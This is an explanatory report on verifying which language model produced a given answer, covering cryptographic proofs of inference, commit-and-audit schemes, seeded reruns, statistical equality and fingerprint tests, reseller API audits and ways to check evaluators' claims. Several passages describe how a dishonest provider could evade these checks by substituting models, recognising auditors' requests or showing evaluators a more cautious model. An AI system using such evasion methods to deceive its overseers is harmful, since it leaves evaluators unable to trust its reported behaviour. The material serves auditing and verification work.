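Two systems from November 2026 brought proofs to models of commercial size. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with outside researchers, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, built Sable. The table also includes a measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* of zkLLM, an older system.

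| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Not stated with the timing | 388 s for one run | 183 kB; 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB; 19 s on one processor core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB; 17 s on 24 threads |

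The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reported that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model. At full speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

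Most of these timings come from the people who built the systems, and other users may not match them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a comparison of published systems, reports times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. When its researchers ran the public version of zkLLM themselves, 32 layers took about 25.5 minutes, while the published time for a 13-billion-weight model was 803 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The researchers used a different type of GPU and artificial weights, so the slower result isn't a failed replication.

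The cost of proving an evaluation is already low. If each of the 200 exchanges filled FlashProve's 1,024-token limit, one H100 could prove them all in about half an hour, and the proofs would take up 3.8 gigabytes. Sable proves a 4,096-token request for about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so 200 would cost about $13 and take up to five hours on one GPU.

Proving every customer's answer would take dozens of times as many GPUs as running the model alone. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running language models, on the same texts. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as its own program for running the model without a proof. A provider with millions of users won't buy that many GPUs, so it would have to prove only a small sample of answers.

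### What the provider would have to serve

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds to a limited number of digits, and the rounding can vary from run to run.

This makes an ordinary answer difficult to prove afterwards. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies generated with floating-point arithmetic, none of which matched the whole-number model's highest-ranked token at every position. An honest provider that had served the usual version to the evaluator might therefore be unable to prove any of the ten disputed answers under the strict rule. FlashProve also offers a looser rule, but a proof under it establishes less.

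The provider could instead serve the whole-number version to everyone, which may not make the model much worse. On two larger benchmarks, Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked a different token first at about 14 per cent of positions in a test text. That difference could easily change which of the 200 prompts draw a harmful answer, even if the overall rate stayed the same. The evaluation therefore has to test the version that customers get.

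An evaluator also has to check what each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a given text, which isn't enough to authenticate a paragraph. The option that checks every token of a stored reply uses the looser rule, and Ticong reports that it made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg objects that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a reply that has been cut short still passes. An evaluator could exploit that by removing a warning from the end. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the rule for when to stop.

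Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the current version only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak something about the weights.

A mistake in the software could also let a false proof through. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol is sound. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run match. The code is a research prototype, and Ticong found no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's commercial services.

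### Committing first and opening some of it later

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a full proof by committing to the whole calculation and proving only parts of it. As the model processes each token, each layer passes a long list of internal values, called activations, to the next. The provider hashes these into a Merkle tree and publishes the root with the answer. A checker then picks some of the values at random, and the provider must reveal them.

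*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured how much time this saves. Committing to all the internal values of one run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for the zkLLM proof. The provider then opens the values and weights along one path through the network, and checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. Each check reveals a few weights to the checker, which a company with a closed model may not accept.

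*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the model's layers and reports results for models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. The Llama-2-70B result comes from a single run.

Checking a random sample of layers works less well against a provider that falsifies only one. Suppose a provider runs 79 layers of an 80-layer model honestly and falsifies the other, so that it can pass off a false answer as the model's output. A checker that samples eight layers at random has only a 10 per cent chance of picking the false one. Across ten false answers, checked independently, the chance of catching at least one rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A provider that wants to save money by substituting a cheaper model would save almost nothing this way, because it would still have to run nearly all of the expensive model.

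CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the software company LambdaClass, is a commit-and-audit system for open-weight models. The provider runs its normal GPU software and records the calculation, which slows the software by 12 to 14 per cent. The client can audit the answer on an ordinary processor. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, so auditing 200 answers of 250 tokens each would take about a minute.

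### Features as fingerprints

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, commits to a much smaller record. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The scheme has four steps:

1. For each token t in the answer, the provider records the 32 strongest features and their values at one agreed layer.
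2. It hashes each record: leafₜ = H("LEAF" ‖ details ‖ t ‖ featuresₜ). The details include the model's name, a nonce, and hashes of the prompt and the answer.
3. It builds a Merkle tree from these hashes and sends the root with the answer.
4. The checker picks random tokens, and the provider opens their records. The checker compares them with reference values from the real model and rejects the answer if the average difference is too large.

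The root and the opened values take up 224 bytes per request. The extra work added 18.5 per cent to the running time for single requests but at most 2.1 per cent when the provider handled 32 at once, as a busy service would.

How large a difference is too large depends on how much honest runs differ, so Liu measured each difference in units of the normal variation between machines and settings. For the smallest model, he set the limit at 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest runs. The closest of the substitutes he trained to imitate that model scored 4.19, and the training made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In all, the scheme detected 17 different attempts at substitution, but Liu tested it only on models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights.

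None of the honest runs exceeded the limit, but none could have, because he set the limit from those same runs. He calculates that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.6 per cent, or about five wrongly rejected answers out of 200. The reference values also come from 96 fixed prompts, and it's hard to see how they would apply to an answer to an unrelated prompt.

Liu designed the scheme to improve on SVIP, a 2024 method in which the checker waits until the provider has answered, then asks for a value derived from the model's internal state. A dishonest provider can answer customers with a cheaper model and run the real one only when somebody asks for that value. In Liu's comparison, his scheme caught all 11 substitutes, while an SVIP-style check caught none.

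That comparison makes his scheme look better than it should, because the cheating provider could use the real model to answer the SVIP check but committed to values from the substitute in the test of his own scheme. A provider could instead run both models on every request, send the substitute's answer and commit to the real model's features. Liu acknowledges that his scheme doesn't catch this, and found that running both models took about as long as serving honestly. The provider would save nothing, which would deter one that wants to cut costs but not one that wants evaluators to see a more cautious model.

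TOPLOC, published in 2025, also makes the provider commit when it answers. It uses a locality-sensitive hash of the activations, which gives similar results for similar inputs, so small rounding differences don't make the check fail. The checker needs the model because the checker has to repeat the calculation to get values to compare. Liu puts TOPLOC's overhead at about 8 per cent and describes the two schemes as complementary.

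### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

Running the prompt again is the most direct check, but even an honest rerun can differ from the original.

One cause is sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. A fixed seed removes this variation because it always produces the same series of random numbers.

Floating-point arithmetic is another cause, because the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they also add up thousands of numbers at a time.

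The order can depend on other users' requests, because providers process requests in batches and a GPU may divide up its sums differently when the batch is larger. Solberg also lists the kernel, the small program that performs each operation on the GPU, as a factor. These differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be quite different.

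Deterministic kernels fix the order of the additions regardless of batch size, but are usually somewhat slower. A rerun with the same weights, hardware, software, settings and seed should then match the original exactly. If the provider also kept a record of all these, the ten disputed answers could be checked word for word.

### Checking one token with a known seed

Without deterministic kernels, the checker has to decide which differences rounding can explain. Suppose the evaluator asked whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. For the first word of the answer, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.70, "Never" 0.25 and "Yes" 0.05. Laid end to end, these fill the range from 0 to 1:

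- "No" covers 0 to 0.70
- "Never" covers 0.70 to 0.95
- "Yes" covers 0.95 to 1

The seed produces a number in this range, and the software picks the word whose stretch contains that number. In the rerun, rounding changes the probabilities slightly, to 0.698, 0.251 and 0.051, so the stretch for "Yes" now starts at 0.949.

| Number from the seed | Transcript | Rerun | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
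| 0.9700 | Yes | Yes | The harmful word is what the model should have produced |
| 0.9495 | Never | Yes | The number is only 0.0005 from the boundary, so rounding explains the difference |
| 0.4000 | Yes | No | Rounding can't move the start of "Yes" from 0.949 to 0.400, so something is wrong |

Without the seed, the checker could calculate only that "Yes" had about a 5 per cent chance, which would fit both a genuine answer and an invented one.

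The checker then moves to the second word, continuing from the transcript's first word rather than its own. Otherwise, one small mismatch would make every later comparison meaningless. Because the checker already has the whole text, it can check all the words in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again.

An evaluator who invents an answer is very unlikely to pass. Even if each invented word had a 70 per cent chance of matching the word the seed produces, the chance that all 250 words would match is 0.7^250, which is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Changing a single word is harder to detect, but the table's last row shows how it could still be caught.

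Neither the provider nor the evaluator should choose the seed alone. The provider could try several seeds and send the mildest answer, and the evaluator could try several and keep the worst. They could instead derive the seed from the first number a randomness beacon publishes after the evaluator has committed to its prompts. Sable derives its seed from a nonce that the client supplies, so the provider cannot choose it.

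### How many tokens a tolerant check needs

A dishonest provider may use a model that differs only slightly from the correct one, such as a copy with more heavily rounded weights. Most tokens will match, and any single mismatch may look like ordinary rounding error. A tolerance-based check therefore measures how much reruns of the correct model differ, adds up the evidence over many tokens, and rejects a batch that differs by more than those reruns do.

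*DiFR* (2025) describes two ways to check an answer by recomputing it. Token-DiFR uses only the tokens and a shared seed, so the provider doesn't have to change its software or send extra data. It reliably detects wrong configurations in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR also compares activations, the model's internal values, and can detect small rounding errors from as few as one token. It doesn't need the seed, but the provider has to supply information about the activations.

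If the 200 answers in the dispute average 250 tokens, they contain 50,000 tokens, which is plenty for Token-DiFR, but the ten harmful answers contain only 2,500. At the recommended batch size, the method also gives one result for the whole batch, so it can't be used to identify which answer is at fault. It works well for checking whether the provider used a slightly altered model throughout the evaluation, but the word-by-word check with a known seed is more useful for ten particular answers.

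### Who can run these checks

| Method | Who can check the answer | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Anyone with the commitment, prompt and reply | Serve a whole-number version and make the proofs |
| Sable | The same, but for open models only | The same, with an agreed seed |
| CommitLLM | A client, for open-weight models | Record each calculation |
| TOPLOC | Someone with the weights | Commit to hashed activations |
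| Rerun with a known seed | Someone with the weights | Use the agreed seed and record its software and settings |

A university or newspaper could rent the hardware and rerun the prompts on an open model, but only the provider or a trusted holder of the weights can rerun them on a closed one. An unsupervised rerun by the provider is little better as evidence than the provider's word, so an embedded evaluator should supervise it, or the holder of an escrowed copy should do it instead. Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage for closed models because the public can check them without access to the weights.

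All these methods compare the answer with a particular set of weights, but showing that the public gets the same weights requires something else. If the model is open, anyone can do part of this by recomputing Sable's commitment from the published files and confirming that it belongs to the advertised model. If the model is closed, the provider could still generate and prove all 200 answers with a cautious version and give everyone else a different one.

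Customers could test for this by demanding proofs of their own answers under the same commitment. If the provider used another model for 10 per cent of requests, 30 random demands would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of those requests. The provider must not know in advance which requests customers will challenge, and it must serve a version of the model that it can prove. If a filter replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, the proof of the model's output won't match what the customer received unless the filter is part of F.

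## Statistical tests of which model answered

An outsider who gets no proof from the provider of which model answered can still look for evidence in the answers. Language models write differently, for example in how often they use certain words, so a large enough batch of answers contains evidence about which model wrote it. The usual method is to compare answers from an endpoint, the address where a service accepts requests, with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The provider doesn't have to help or even know about the test.

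### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the idea to AI services. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to the reference model, and collects several answers to each prompt. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The auditor then computes

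D = (average k within the reference answers) + (average k within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the reference model answers a question about mixing bleach and ammonia with "No, never" and "No, don't", and the endpoint answers "Yes, carefully" and "Yes, outdoors". If each word counts as one token, the two answers within each set share their first token, so the first two averages are both 1. The two sets have no words in common, so the average between them is 0 and D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the endpoint had answered "No, stop" and "No, please", the average between the sets would also have been 1, and D would have been 0.

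D is rarely exactly zero for real batches, even when the same model wrote both. The auditor can therefore pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a D as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference. At this threshold, the test will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of endpoints that do serve the reference model.

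A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues compared 250 answers from each side, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. The median power was 77.4 per cent against copies of a model that had been quantised (their weights rounded more heavily) or watermarked (a hidden statistical mark added to their text). The test always detected a swap for a different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

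In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the weights. The test can't distinguish a lower temperature from changed weights.

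Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and the company's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses Liang's role and states that none of the companies saw the work before publication. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, so passing the tests is not good evidence that an endpoint runs the original weights.

### Small changes and partial substitution

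A provider that wants to save money is more likely to serve a rounded copy of the right model than a completely different one. It might also use the copy for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several tests in these harder conditions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise a model's style | It told quantised copies from originals 49–52% of the time, when guessing would give 50% |
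| Asking the model what it is | The answers gave only the model family and developer; questions about size or quantisation succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantised copy 77.8% |
| Model Equality Testing | Power fell to about 5% when 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy |
| Comparing the text word for word, with no random sampling | Commercial endpoints never exactly matched a local copy of the same model on 100 prompts |

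In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was right about 98 per cent of the time when the models were unrelated, and about 80 per cent when one was a smaller version of the other. Model Equality Testing flags 5 per cent of endpoints that serve the claimed model, so a power of 5 per cent is no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20 per cent even when every answer came from the quantised copy. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues, who reported good results against every alteration in their main simulation except the mildest rounding.

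Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. The provider has to return these values, and an auditor needs the model's weights to check them, as with other forms of recomputation. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not return log-probabilities.

A provider can also defeat many of these tests by recognising an auditor's requests and answering them with the right model.

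### API-TAIL: counting answers that don't fit

Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and sometimes a standard system prompt, usually without documenting these settings. A test that assumes one exact configuration will wrongly flag some of them, while a more lenient test will miss providers that send only some requests to another model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish changes in settings from this partial substitution. Changing the settings shifts all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unusual for the requested model.

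The score for an answer depends on how surprising its tokens are. For each token t, the auditor runs the claimed model on the text so far and computes:

- sₜ = −ln(the probability the model gave to token t), which is the surprise
- Hₜ, the average surprise the auditor should expect at that point
- σₜ², the variance of the surprise

The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

In the earlier example, the model gave the first word "No" a probability of 0.70, "Never" 0.25 and "Yes" 0.05. The surprise is 0.36 for "No", 1.39 for "Never" and 3.00 for "Yes". The average is 0.75 and the variance is 0.46. A one-word answer of "Yes" would score (3.00 − 0.75) / √0.46, or about 3.3, while "No" would score −0.6. The real model would still output "Yes" one time in 20, so a single word proves little. In a longer answer, the high and low surprise values from the real model's words tend to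 cancel out, while the extra surprise from another model's unusual words adds up.

A complete audit works like this:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and receives one answer to each.
2. It scores all the answers at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature T that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of unusual settings.
3. It counts K, the number of answers that still score above 3.
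4. It flags the endpoint if K is greater than a threshold.

To find the threshold, the auditor generates answers with its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, it finds the number of odd answers that 95 per cent of honest batches don't exceed, then uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. The thresholds in the study ranged from 5 to 8 odd answers out of 200.

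Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial services. They looked at two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 0.069. They then simulated providers that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. The table gives the power to detect this with 200 requests, for answers of up to 30 tokens and up to 400 tokens.

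| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
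| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved the previous release of the claimed model. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raised the power in the two short-answer cases to 0.62 and 0.71. It didn't help with longer answers from the developer's own service, where the power never rose above 0.07, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. A provider that quietly kept customers on the previous release could therefore pass. This is a serious gap for evaluations because the evaluator may want to measure the difference between the two releases.

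These results are much better than those of the older tests. When Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and calibrated it to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it never detected 10 per cent substitution by the previous Qwen release or by the smaller Gemma model. The researchers work for TokenRhythm Technologies and adapted the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

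The false-alarm figure also depends on the 26 endpoints having served the models their providers claimed. Mei and colleagues judged this from the providers' advertising and documentation, plus a short test of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting. Nobody checked which weights were running. If one of the 26 was substituting a model and the audit passed it, the study would have counted that missed substitution as a correct result.

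An endpoint can also fail an audit while running the right weights. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent of those with longer ones. An evaluator might want to know about the added prompt, but it would be wrong to report that the provider had switched models.

The probability that a flagged endpoint has substituted a model also depends on how common substitution is. With the least favourable figures, a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.069, a flag multiplies the odds of substitution by 0.69 / 0.069 = 10. If one endpoint in ten substitutes a model, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, so the probability that the flagged endpoint has done so is only about 53 per cent. A second audit with new prompts would help. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

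Mei and colleagues need the claimed model's weights to compute the scores, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

### Fingerprints of closed models

For a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's official API as the reference. Fingerprinting means identifying a model from patterns in its answers, and some of the most useful patterns come from very simple questions. For example, each language model tends to favour certain numbers when asked to pick one at random. If one model picks 7 in 35 of 50 attempts and another picks it in 15, an auditor can tell them apart from these answers alone.

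Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn this into a formal test. They ask an endpoint each of five multiple-choice questions about 50 times and compare the answers with those from the official service. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two endpoints behave identically. Their method of combining the five p-values keeps several weak results from hiding a strong one. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 combine to about 0.005 when weighted equally.

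Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including closed ones, in all 240 combinations of claimed model and substitute, and report high detection rates. In their analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. As with API-TAIL, a change in configuration can trigger a rejection, and they state that they assess an endpoint's behaviour, not its weights.

*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with its own reference. With so few comparisons, though, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what fraction of requests goes to the substitute, which a reader needs to judge how much of an evaluation to discard.

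These tests are designed to catch resellers. If the provider in the 10-of-200 dispute is also the developer, its official API is itself in question, and the evaluator has no independent reference to compare it with. However, an evaluator who suspects special treatment could compare the answers its own account receives with those an ordinary customer's account receives. A clear difference would show that the provider serves the two accounts differently, but not which model either one gets.

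### The audit of unofficial APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the reseller audit that Guan cited in his proposal for signed responses. It covers what it calls shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't disclose how they reach the model. The audit found 17 of these services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. In the audit's starting sample from two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 papers whose code called a language-model API used at least one of these services.

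The researchers tested only three of the 17 in depth. Each offered eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap identified a different model from the advertised one on 11 of the 24, which is the 45.83 per cent that Guan quoted. On six test endpoints the researchers had set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, false flags would account for about one of the 11 mismatches.

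But some of the 11 results are odd. LLMmap identified one reseller's GPT-5-mini as the full GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o. A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model. It also identified GPT-5 from two resellers as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Such a small model is unlikely to come that close. The resellers may have been using something other than GPT-5, but LLMmap probably named the wrong substitute. The researchers treat a match as support for a substitution, not proof.

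The largest difference in performance was 47.21 percentage points, on a medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of the questions correctly through Google's API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. LLMmap nevertheless confirmed the model's identity on all three resellers. The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. A model could therefore pass the identity check while the evaluator still publishes a result that is badly wrong for the official service.

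Safety results changed too. On one attack designed to get around a model's safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so an evaluation run through a reseller would have made the model look safer than it was. On another attack, GPT-5-mini's score through one reseller was double the official score, although both were very low (0.04 and 0.02).

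When a paper attributes answers from one of the 17 services to GPT-5, its readers can't be sure that GPT-5 wrote them. This doesn't mean that 45.83 per cent of the 187 papers are wrong, because Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the papers' experiments. They also make no claim about the 14 services they didn't test. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can test them now.

In the 10-of-200 dispute, an evaluator that had used an unofficial reseller would have a weak case. The developer could reasonably reply that the ten answers came from somebody else's model. Evaluators should use the official API wherever they can. When they can't, Zhang and colleagues recommend that they:

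- publish the endpoint's address, the claimed model version, the price tier and the dates of access
- test the endpoint before the evaluation, then again every day or every few thousand requests
- publish the raw responses with their timing and token counts
- report the results of the identity tests next to the main findings

Paying more is no protection, since the resellers' prices did not predict how far their accuracy fell below the official service's.

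### Rerunning the evaluator's prompts

The tests so far check the provider. To check the evaluator, outsiders can send the published prompts to the same system and see whether they get similar answers. If the evaluator claims that a prompt draws a harmful answer in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the claimed rate of harmful answers is 30 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so 20 harmless answers would be strong evidence against the claim. If the claimed rate is 1 per cent, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so 20 harmless answers would be almost no evidence against it. The last column of the table shows how many runs are needed before the chance of seeing none falls below 5 per cent.

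| Claimed rate | Chance of none in 20 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0008 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 2,995 |

The number of runs needed to catch a rare failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. A provider that reports 20 runs of a prompt without a problem has therefore given little evidence about whether such a failure occurs.

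The outsiders may also see some harmful answers but fewer than the evaluator claimed. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the chance of two or fewer in 20 runs is about 3.5 per cent. Two harmful answers would suggest that the evaluator overstated the rate, but would also confirm that the system gives such answers.

The evaluator's own figure may rest on very few runs. Suppose it got its 30 per cent from three harmful answers in ten, and outsiders then get none in 20. If the rate was the same throughout, the chance that all three harmful answers would fall among the evaluator's ten runs is

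10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28 ≈ 0.03

That is still suspicious, but much less so than 0.0008. Evaluators should therefore publish how many times they ran each prompt. If they report only that the system gave a certain answer once, it is almost impossible to refute the claim by rerunning the prompt, because the system could give that answer rarely enough to be consistent with any number of harmless ones.

Like the earlier calculations for the 200 prompts, these assume that the system has not changed since the evaluation. They also assume that the outsiders use the same settings and the same definition of "harmful". An evaluator can prepare for later changes by saving a few hundred answers to ordinary prompts on the day of the evaluation. Gao and colleagues point out that an endpoint's earlier answers can serve as the reference sample. If a later comparison finds a difference, outsiders will know that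 a failed replication may be due to a change the provider made. If it finds none, the system may still have changed in ways the comparison can't detect, such as a new filter that blocks only the published prompts.

Even a successful replication doesn't authenticate the published answers. An evaluator that knew a prompt produced a harmful answer 30 per cent of the time could write a shocking one itself, and every rerun would seem to confirm it. Endpoint tests don't help either. API-TAIL passes a batch of 200 with several odd answers, so an invented answer could go unnoticed among 199 genuine ones. A genuine but unusual answer could also score above 3. Guan describes fingerprinting and equality tests as inferential, unlike a provider's signature on a single response.
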